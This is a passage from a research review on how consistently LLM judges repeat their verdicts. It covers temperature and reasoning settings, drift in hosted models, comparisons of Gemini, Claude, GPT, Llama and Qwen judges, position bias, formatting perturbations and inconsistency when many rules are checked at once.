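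Developers can no longer lower the temperature for many newer models. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a developer sets any temperature other than the default. An intermediary may instead ignore the setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7* guide.

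*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) suggests that losing control of the temperature could make a judge less consistent. Each of its judges graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, gave 15 of the students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which in this setup could not run below temperature 1, gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

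### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge chooses each token of its reasoning based on the tokens before it, so an early difference can change the rest. In the Feynman test, only eight of the 1,000 answers differed from the others at the 103rd token, but there were 80 different versions by the end. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same effect in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in early tokens lead to different chains of thought and can change the final answer.

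If each token has a 0.1% chance of differing from the usual choice, a one-word verdict would differ in about 1 in 1,000 runs, but a 300-token explanation would differ somewhere in about 26% of runs. Most of these differences are harmless, because "the deadline is missing" and "no deadline appears" lead to the same verdict. But a difference in the part of the explanation about whether "within two weeks" counts as a deadline could change the verdict.

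Reasoning can also hide how close the decision was. After a judge writes that the reply gives no deadline, it may give "fail" a probability of 99%. In another run, it may argue the opposite and give "pass" 99%. A high probability for the final word is therefore weak evidence that the verdict will repeat.

Yorke's results with GPT-4.1 fit this account, because the model's outcomes changed least when the instructions asked only for a verdict. The option of getting a verdict without reasoning is also disappearing on some models. According to Anthropic's release notes, developers cannot turn off thinking on Claude Opus 5.5.

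### Changes to a hosted model

Repeated runs on one day cannot reveal a change that happens later. Suppose three runs in March all agree on 97% of items, and so do three runs in June. The judge looks equally stable in both months, but its majority verdicts could have changed on 8% of the items between March and June.

A judge's behavior can change even when its model name stays the same. According to tianpan.co, an alias such as "latest" can start to point to different weights, a different hidden prompt or a different safety filter without any change in the developer's code. A change in an intermediary can have a similar effect. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of the settings that control how much newer Claude models reason. When it began applying that setting, a judge whose requests included it may have started to reason more or less.

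Companies also announce changes to models already in use. Anthropic reported on November 3, 2026, that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some other existing models carries a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that identifies text as AI-generated. Watermarks often work by slightly influencing which tokens the model chooses, so a watermark could in principle change a close verdict.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used GPT-4.1, at temperature 0, to grade a full set of answers to medical questions twice, on different days. Some individual comparisons changed between win, tie and loss, but the ranking of 13 types of error stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This is reassuring about the overall conclusions, but it does not show how much of the change came from the passage of time, because two runs on the same day would also have differed somewhat.

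To separate drift over time from variation between repeated runs, a developer can run the judge on a fixed set of items several times on each of several dates, then compare the disagreement between dates with the disagreement within each date. Naming an exact model version in each request removes one cause of drift, but only until that version is retired. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both Ayyagari and Yorke used as a judge, for retirement on November 30, 2026.

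### Borderline items and vague criteria

Sampling and rounding have the most effect when two verdicts are nearly tied. If a judge gives "pass" a probability of 99% on an item, two runs at temperature 1 will disagree about 2% of the time. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the scores can alter the choice only if the two leading tokens are nearly tied. Changed verdicts therefore tend to be concentrated in a minority of items.

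In Yagubyan's study, verdicts flipped more often on coding, writing and reasoning tasks than on knowledge and roleplay tasks, where both judges had flip rates below 5%. Task type accounted for about 31% of the variation in flip rates, but with ten types and only 29 tasks, much of that could be due to chance.

A vague criterion can make an ordinary answer borderline. Suppose the criterion is that the refund reply states the deadline, and the reply tells the customer to "get in touch within two weeks". A judge could reasonably pass or fail it, because the reply doesn't give a starting point for the two weeks. The developer could rewrite the criterion to require either a calendar date or a number of days and a starting point, which would probably make the verdict more consistent.

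*RubricsTree* (2026) offers some evidence that detailed criteria make a judge's scores more consistent. It compared a detailed rubric for health-advice systems with a baseline of general principles. Across temperatures and judge models, repeated scores for the same item had a variance of 0.002 to 0.005 with the rubric and 0.005 to 0.018 with the principles. The gap remained at temperature 0.1, so sampling was not the main cause. Some of the improvement may come from averaging, since errors on separate criteria partly cancel out.

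The material a judge receives can matter as much as the criteria. In *RubricCraft* (2026), a judge graded 242 spreadsheet tasks three times. When the files lacked stored results for their formulas, the judge could not see what it was supposed to check, and its pass-or-fail verdict changed on 14.5% to 16.5% of the tasks, depending on the rubric. After the researchers recalculated the files to include the results, the verdict changed on 6.2% of the tasks under one rubric.

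A cutoff can also turn a small change in score into a different verdict. With a pass mark of 70, a drop from 71 to 69 reverses the verdict, while a drop from 95 to 85 does not. This may explain why up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs in *Benchmark Factory* (2026), even though repetition accounted for almost none of the variation in scores. Most of that variation came from differences between tasks.

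Running a second judge on the same items helps show whether the item or the judge is causing the verdict to change. On Yagubyan's two ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a mean flip rate of 27%. A developer who had tested only GPT-4.1-mini might have blamed the questions. When several judges change their verdicts on the same item, it is better to check the wording of the criterion first.

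## How much do Gemini, Claude, Llama and other models differ in self-consistency?

In the largest comparison so far, two runs of the same judge at temperature 0 disagreed on between 1% and 16% of items, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The company that made a judge doesn't reliably predict its disagreement rate, since models from one company often differ as much from each other as from other companies' models. Results for the same model can also vary between studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks almost perfectly stable in one study and ordinary in another.

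### Seventeen judges on two benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine companies for agreement with human labels, and 17 of them for self-consistency. The 17 judges compared pairs of answers from two benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 pairs, labeled with the answer that human experts preferred. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled by objective correctness. All judges ran at temperature 0 with caching turned off and saw each pair in both orders. Seven mostly older models judged every item five times, and ten mostly newer ones did so three times.

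| Judge | Runs | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench | Test–retest reliability, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.988 | 0.915 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 0.960 | 0.941 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.958 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0.955 | 0.891 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 0.954 | 0.892 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
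| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0.932 | 0.933 |

The lowest figures belong to two Chinese models that are not in the table, MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench (0.888) and GLM-5 on JudgeBench (0.840).

Norman and colleagues describe these figures as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, but they appear to be plain pairwise self-agreement. GLM-5's majority-match rate on JudgeBench was 0.919 over three runs. If every split was two to one, the runs disagreed on 24.3% of items, and two randomly chosen runs agreed on 83.8%, almost exactly the reported 0.840. With three possible verdicts, alpha could have been at most about 0.76 and was probably nearer 0.7. The other judges' figures fit the same pattern.

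Two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed on about 2% of MT-Bench items, and two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on about 6.5%. The usual rule that an alpha above 0.80 is good does not apply to these figures.

### Harder items change the order

Fourteen of the 17 judges were less stable on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the average fell from 0.944 to 0.913. Llama 3.3 70B's runs disagreed on 10.8% of items, up from 4.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from second place to eighth. GPT-5.4 rose from thirteenth to fifth because most of the other judges became less stable while its figure hardly changed.

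Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was more self-consistent on JudgeBench (0.974) than on MT-Bench (0.958), and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed level. Both also agreed with JudgeBench's labels more often than any other judge did. A plausible explanation is that a strong model usually finds one answer on JudgeBench clearly right, whereas many MT-Bench pairs are a matter of taste. If so, JudgeBench, which is hard for Llama, is fairly easy for Opus. A developer choosing between two judges can't assume that the more self-consistent one on a public benchmark will also be more self-consistent on the company's own material.

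Small differences in the table mean little. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals for individual judges. If the 350 JudgeBench items were independent, the 95% interval around a figure of 0.93 would be about ±0.02. That is narrow enough to separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from Claude Haiku 4.5, but not Claude Sonnet 4 from GPT-5.4. MT-Bench has more pairs, but they are not independent because they all come from the same 80 questions.

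The unequal run counts also distort the study's majority-match rate, which tends to be higher when there are fewer runs. On JudgeBench, Kimi K2.5, with three runs, had a higher majority-match rate than Claude Haiku 4.5, with five (0.951 against 0.944), although Kimi's runs agreed with each other slightly less often (0.901 against 0.906). The test–retest column does not have this problem, though an estimate from three runs is less precise than one from five.

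The results are mostly for judges that could not reason at length. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens. An exception was MiniMax M2.7, for which their configuration table lists no suppression of reasoning and notes verbose output. This may partly explain why it came last on MT-Bench. They also ran most of the open models, including Llama and Qwen, through the hosting company Fireworks, so the figures could differ on another host. The number of judges in the consistency test is 16 in the main text and 17 in the appendix. The figures here come from the appendix, which lists every judge.

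### Families and versions

Google's two judges averaged 0.947 on JudgeBench, Anthropic's four averaged 0.938, and OpenAI's five averaged 0.902. The gap between Google and Anthropic is much smaller than the range within either company, which was 0.915 to 0.978 for Google and 0.906 to 0.974 for Anthropic. The averages also mix models of different sizes and prices. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) therefore compares the companies only on their low-cost models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and uses two larger Claude models to show the effect of size separately.

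Qwen 3 8B, the smallest of the 17 judges, was the most stable on both benchmarks, so a larger judge is not necessarily more stable. However, Qwen 3 8B also had the strongest tendency to favor an answer because of its position.

The evidence on Llama is similarly mixed. Llama 3.3 70B was in the middle of the group on MT-Bench and twelfth on JudgeBench. Haldar and Hockenmaier found low self-agreement in Llama 3.1. But *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which had two small models score each response three times on a local computer, found an exact consistency of 97.3% for Llama 3 8B and 92.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. Norman and colleagues found the reverse order with other versions of these models. None of these studies supports a general statement about Llama as a judge.

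Newer models are not reliably more stable than older ones. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less stable than Sonnet 4 on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 11.1% of MT-Bench items, compared with 4.1% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4 was less stable than GPT-4.1 on MT-Bench but considerably more stable on JudgeBench.

Ayyagari found a similar split between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. On Arena-Hard, where the judge chose between two answers, disagreement between runs fell from 5.2% with Sonnet 4.5 to 3.6% with Sonnet 4.6. On MT-Bench, the judges scored each model's answers separately from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari checked how often the lead between two models changed from one run to the next. On the first question of each pair, it changed in 12.2% of comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 and 14.7% with Sonnet 4.6. Temperature can also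 affect how versions compare. Yagubyan found that GPT-4.1-mini was about as steady as the older GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1 but less steady at temperature 0.

A new version can also be stricter or more lenient than the old one while being just as self-consistent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compares the severity of successive versions on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. A change in severity matters when a fixed score separates a pass from a fail, and rerunning only the new judge cannot reveal it. A developer who upgrades a judge therefore needs to compare the old and new judges' scores on the same items.

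### Numerical scores and strictness

Judges that give numerical scores can vary in smaller steps than judges that pick a winner. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested five models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They scored a company chatbot's answers to real user questions for relevance, accuracy and completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model repeated the scoring ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1.

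Lowering the temperature improved consistency much more in some models than in others. Gemini's scores varied at temperature 1, and on a few questions its accuracy score jumped between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 its scores hardly varied. The two GPT models also became clearly more consistent. The Claude models' consistency barely changed, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. Completeness was the least stable of the three criteria overall, perhaps because a judge has to determine what a full answer would contain before it can assess how much is missing.

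Part of Gemini's advantage may come from leniency. At temperature 1, it gave most answers the top score for accuracy in nearly every run, which left little room for its scores to vary. Ayyagari found a similar pattern with another Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10, while three Claude judges averaged between 7.64 and 8.33. The leading model in a pair changed less often when Gemini was the judge than when either Claude Sonnet model was. But leniency doesn't fully explain the differences in consistency, because Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.90 and was the most consistent of the four.

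The models in Lau's study also applied the criteria differently. For one question, both Claude models scored the answer near zero for relevance and accuracy because it described business tools instead of the assistant's own abilities. The GPT and Gemini models rated the same answer highly. Another user asked for a sequence diagram, and the chatbot explained why it could not supply one. Gemini gave this answer 1 for completeness because it fully explained the limitation, while a GPT model gave it 0.5 because it suggested no alternatives. Lau's prompt told the judges to give 0 to answers saying the chatbot could not help, so it is not obvious that either score was right. Running the models more times would not settle disagreements like these, because each model interpreted the criterion in its own way.

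Lau's data are private because the answers contain company information, so other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same items. Some of the measured variation may come from the software that read the scores. Lau reports that the judges sometimes departed from the required format, which led to invalid or miscalculated scores. In a pilot study by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because the response reached the length limit. Requiring a structured response almost eliminated these failures.

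### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 gets such different results

Norman and colleagues ranked Claude Haiku 4.5 eleventh of 17 on MT-Bench, where two runs disagreed on 6.5% of items. Lau found that the model's scores still varied at temperature 0. In Ayyagari's full test, also at temperature 0, two runs disagreed on only 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons, a fiftieth of the MT-Bench rate, and on 0.24% of those on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 user requests.

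Caching could account for some of the gap. Norman and colleagues turned it off, but Ayyagari took no steps to prevent it. Haiku changed a few verdicts, so not all of its responses can have come from a cache, but some may have. If so, the true rate would be higher than 0.13%.

Ayyagari's pilot study suggests that easier comparisons and a structured response form may also explain Haiku's consistency in the full test. In the pilot, which used 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku's runs disagreed about 2.9% of the time, roughly 20 times as often as in the full test. The pilot compared two models from the same Gemini generation and took the verdict from ordinary text. The full test compared ten models with an early version of GPT-4, which probably made the winner clearer, and required Haiku to submit its verdict through a structured form. The test changed in similar ways for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its disagreement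 rate fell only from 6.2–7.6% in the pilot to 4.9% in the full test. The studies cannot show how much of Haiku's improvement came from easier comparisons, the new form or caching.

In Ayyagari's data, the four judges differed in how many comparisons they judged inconsistently, but hardly at all in how often their verdicts conflicted on those comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 14%, and Haiku on 0.4%. On the comparisons where a judge's verdict changed, pairs of runs disagreed between 34% and 40% of the time for all four judges. The useful figure for a developer is therefore the share of comparisons on which the verdict ever changes, provided that every candidate gets the same number of runs.

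### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced most of the models in these three studies. Studies published between September and November 2026 give figures for some newer judges, though usually for fewer items or narrower tasks. None of them gives a rerun figure for Gemini 4, and the newest Gemini judge with one is Gemini 3.5 Flash.

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, tested 11 judge configurations. Each one checked the same reports against 402 rubric criteria three times. The table shows all-run agreement for nine of them.

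| Judge | Reasoning | Temperature | All-run agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Off | 0 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 0 | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 0 | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 0 | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | Default | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | Default | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 0 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Default | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | Default | 91.3% |

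The settings mattered more than the choice between Gemini and GPT. With high reasoning and the default temperature, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 were within 0.8 percentage points of each other, or about three criteria out of 402. Changing Gemini 3.1 Pro's settings moved its agreement by 4.3 points. DeepSeek was less stable than Gemini 3.1 Pro under both settings they shared.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found even smaller differences between companies. When the researchers reran prompts from a pilot study, the scores changed on 7 of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. These counts are too small to distinguish the first three models. The researchers had also changed the form of the request since the pilot and reran only the prompts whose earlier replies they had reused, so the counts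 do not cleanly measure self-consistency. Gemma ran at temperature 0 through a different service, while the intermediary that handled the other three set their temperature without reporting it.

Two studies include models from OpenAI's GPT-6 series. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges read records of failed attempts by AI agents and named the step where each attempt went wrong. Over three passes on 20 records, the GPT-6 judges named the same step all three times for most records, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 did so for fewer than half. The newer models were more consistent in this test, although 20 records is a small sample. The task is also demanding, because even moving from step 14 to step 15 between passes counts as a changed answer.

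*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to classify material for political science research, with reasoning off and the temperature at 0. When the researchers sent identical requests in a pilot and again in the full run, the model returned the same answer 95.3% to 97.1% of the time. This suggests that even a recent model with its reasoning off will not repeat every answer, though classification differs somewhat from judging another model's output, and the model or its servers may have changed between runs.

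### Steady on each criterion, unsteady overall

The most informative test of current models, in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5 as judges. AI agents wrote follow-ups to published or forthcoming scientific papers, and each judge graded 52 of these submissions four times against two detailed rubrics. One rubric covered integrity, such as whether the reported numbers matched the experiment logs, and the other covered the scientific requirements a researcher had set.

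| What all four runs had to agree on | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a single integrity criterion | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Rating on a single scientific criterion | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Whether the submission passed the integrity check | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude was more consistent on individual criteria, but GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent on the overall grade. The 95% intervals for the overall grade, 79% to 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 47% to 68% for Claude, do not overlap.

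This happens because a submission passes the integrity check only if it meets every criterion. If it clearly fails one, changes to the judge's ratings on the others don't affect the result. If it clearly meets all but one, a changed rating on the remaining criterion reverses the result. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude more often changed ratings on the deciding criteria, while GPT-6 Astra more often changed ratings on submissions that were failing anyway.

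Strictness can make a judge look consistent. GPT-6 Astra never passed a submission on both integrity and completeness, so its four runs had 100% agreement on that combined decision. Its runs might agree less often on better submissions, where more decisions would be close. The two judges also ran in their own companies' agent software, Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Claude, which may have affected how each searched the files for evidence.

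A developer who uses a rubric to decide whether to ship a product should measure self-consistency on the final decision as well as on the separate criteria. In this test, Claude was more self-consistent than GPT-6 Astra on the criteria but less so on the final grades.

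## Does a self-consistent judge hold its verdict when irrelevant details change?

A judge can repeat every verdict on identical input and still change many of them when the input differs only in the order of two answers, a few blank lines in an essay, or the other criteria in the rubric. Identical reruns cannot reveal these faults because the detail that influences the judge never changes.

### Four pairs in both orders

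Suppose a judge compares how two customer-service assistants, X and Y, answer four questions. The developer submits each pair of answers twice, once with X's first and once with Y's first.

| Question | Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X |
| 2 | X | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | X | Y |

On questions 2 and 4, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. If the developer repeats all eight judgments and gets the same eight verdicts, the judge is perfectly self-consistent. But X wins three questions when its answers come first and only one when they come second, so the order decides which assistant looks better.

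The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. In the example, it is two out of four, or 50%. Position bias measures how far the judge leans toward one position overall. Norman and colleagues define it as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is whichever answer comes first and the judge sees every pair in both orders. The first answer wins six times out of eight in the example, so the position bias is 0.25. A judge that always picked the first answer would score 0.5.

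A judge can have no position bias and still flip often. If the judge had picked the answer listed second both times on question 4, the answer listed first would have won four times out of eight. The position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 50%.

### Swapping the answers for 17 judges

On MT-Bench, the two most self-consistent judges in Norman and colleagues' study also had the most position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest figure of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox.

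The table compares the share of verdicts that changed between identical runs (one minus the test–retest figure) with the position flip rate.

| Judge | MT-Bench, rerun | MT-Bench, swap | JudgeBench, rerun | JudgeBench, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 2.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6% | 7.7% | 10.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.5% | 12.3% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
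| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Swapping the order of the answers changed about as many of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts as rerunning the judge did, so the order seems to have had almost no effect. For Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, swapping changed more than 20 times as many verdicts as rerunning did. The comparison is rough because Norman and colleagues do not explain how they combined several runs into one flip rate.

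Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the average flip rate rose from 9.9% to 17.3%. Llama 3.3 70B had the steepest rise, from 7.7% to 25.3%. Some of its rise is ordinary noise, since its reruns also disagreed more often on JudgeBench. The rest is probably because position matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually tell on JudgeBench, and they flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

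The company that made a judge is also a poor predictor of its position bias. Of the 21 judges given this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias, at 0.002, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second highest.

The flip rates are easier to interpret than the bias figures. If there are no ties, position bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, because in a flipped pair the favored position wins both judgments when its fair share is one. Nine of the 17 judges have bias figures above that limit, including Qwen 3 8B, whose two figures are almost equal. How Norman and colleagues counted ties may explain this, or the bias figures may be the gap between the two positions' win rates. Either way, the ranking of the most biased judges probably holds. Another limitation is that the results come from a single prompt.

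A developer can deal with position bias by running every pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves some pairs without a clear winner. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, that would be about 128 with Qwen 3 8B, compared with about eight with Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing the order at random requires only one judgment per pair and stops the bias from always helping the same assistant, but individual verdicts then depend partly on chance.

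### Spacing, paraphrase and length

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present free software from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, that alters the material a judge receives in several ways:

- Layout tests add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces within lines, or indent lines, leaving the words alone.
- A paraphrase test changes the wording but keeps the meaning.
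- Length tests expand or compress the text while keeping the same facts.
- A "label flip" rewrites the text so that it deserves the opposite verdict.
- A stability test submits unaltered copies.

The expected verdict stays the same in every test except the label flip. GPT-4o mini wrote the altered versions, and Gemini 3 Pro checked that the expected verdict was right for each one. Human reviewers could then accept, edit or reject each version. A judge's score is the share of items on which it gives the expected verdict.

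Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on ten items from each of three benchmarks. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge decides whether a response is harmful, and in PERSUADE it scores a student's essay from 1 to 6. The table shows how far, on average, each judge's PERSUADE scores were from the expected scores. The results identify the three layout tests only by number, and the table is based on the assumption that the numbers follow the order in which the paper describes the tests.

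| Change to the essay | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Blank lines | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Indentation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Longer | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Shorter | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Claude and Gemini did worst on the four tests that involved blank lines, paraphrase and changes of length. The effect is clearest for Gemini, whose error was 0.4 points on unaltered essays and more than a point on those four tests. Llama's largest error was on the unaltered essays, so no alteration can explain it, and it shows how noisy a test with ten essays is. A judge that gets four items out of ten right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 74% for its accuracy.

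The stability test by Dev and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that changes in formatting hurt judges' performance more than changes in wording do. On HarmBench, the four judges gave the expected verdict on 68% of unaltered copies, 72% of paraphrases and an average of 56% across the three layout tests, which fits the conclusion. On FORTRESS, however, they did worse on paraphrases (58%) than on the layout tests (78%). On PERSUADE, they did slightly better on the layout tests (43%) than on unaltered copies (38%), so formatting changes did not cause most of the errors there.

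Norman and colleagues found little sign that an answer's length affects the verdict. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was never above 0.011. This doesn't contradict the RAND results, because Norman's judges chose between two existing answers, while the RAND judges scored rewritten versions of one essay.

A further test used records of AI agents at work from the AgentHarm benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. Models edited 16 records to add violations of the rubric and 16 to bring them closer to it, and people corrected many of the edits. Claude missed five of the 16 added violations, while each of the other judges missed two. Gemini wrongly failed four of the 16 improved records, while each of the others wrongly failed one. Claude's errors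 in this test were mostly too lenient, and Gemini's were mostly too strict.

### One rule alone and the same rule among many

The other criteria in a prompt can also change a verdict. A user asked an AI model whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old who had trouble sleeping. The response gave a dose and tentatively suggested trying melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked this response against a single rule forbidding regulated advice, but found none when it checked the response against 57 rules at once, including that one.

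The example comes from *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a 2026 Princeton study by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues. Six judges checked 500 responses against a simplified version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a response broke the rules, first with each rule in a separate request and then with all 57 in one.

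The verdict on the whole set should be "yes" if any separate verdict is "yes", "unsure" if none is "yes" but at least one is "unsure", and "no" otherwise. The table shows how often the judges broke this rule under three prompts for the whole set.

| Judge | Asked only for an overall verdict | Told to consider each rule first | Required to write a verdict for each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
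| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Random variation between runs does not explain these rates. Liao and colleagues repeated every request five times at temperature 1. As they added rules, disagreement between repeats stayed low, while inconsistency rose from about 10–30% of responses with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

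When the judges wrote down a verdict for each rule, their overall verdict almost always matched what they had written, so the change came from how they applied each rule. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set, and nearly all of these rates were lower. Many of the largest drops were for rules about style, such as "Be creative", but all six judges also became more lenient on the rule against pursuing objectives other than the ones given.

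The headline rates probably overstate the problem for any single rule, because one "yes" or "unsure" among 57 separate verdicts is enough to make an overall "no" count as inconsistent. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 1% of its separate checks, and these errors were independent, 44% of blameless responses would get at least one false alarm across the 57 checks. Repeating the requests would not remove these errors if the judge made the same ones every time. The study also has no correct labels, so a lenient verdict in the full set may sometimes be the better one. For example, a judge that sees only "Be creative" may fail a plain answer to a medical question, even though nobody wanted a creative answer.

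None of the prompts solved the problem. Requiring a written verdict for each rule helped three judges but made Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Glimmer less consistent. Listing each rule's level of authority, as the original Model Spec does, helped Gemma, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, made Claude and Muse Glimmer worse, and had no clear effect on Olmo.

Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the one implied by its original verdicts on the separate rules. Its inconsistency on new responses fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on separate rules. The same training also reduced the inconsistency of a small Qwen model, but that model's verdicts became much less useful because it found a violation in almost every response.

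Rewriting the rules improved consistency without changing the judge. In an automated process, one copy of Gemma revised the rules to make them clearer, while another looked for cases that were still ambiguous. The two best revisions changed 17.8% and 21.4% of responses from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% from consistent to inconsistent. Both revisions added rules for priority and exceptions. A developer would still need to check that the new rules keep the intended meaning of the old ones.

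With ordinary grading rubrics, a judge's verdict on one criterion can also change when it grades other criteria at the same time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, had Qwen and Llama models grade answers against each criterion separately and then against up to ten criteria together. All the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a grading with a different random seed. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave a criterion the same verdict in both settings only 88.7% of the time, and all the verdicts matched for only 36% of the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73.3% and 8%.

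Changes that should have made no difference also affected the scores. On scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores on only 26% of answers when the criteria were reordered. Qwen3-32B kept all its scores on 20% of answers when criteria from unrelated conversations were added to the list. Here scores moved in both directions. In one example, the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4 while the factual support score fell from 3 to 2.

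A self-consistency figure from a test with one criterion per request may therefore not apply to a system that checks ten in one request. Separate requests avoid this problem but cost more. Yu and colleagues acknowledge, though, that presenting related criteria together may sometimes help a judge.

### The same answer on different scales

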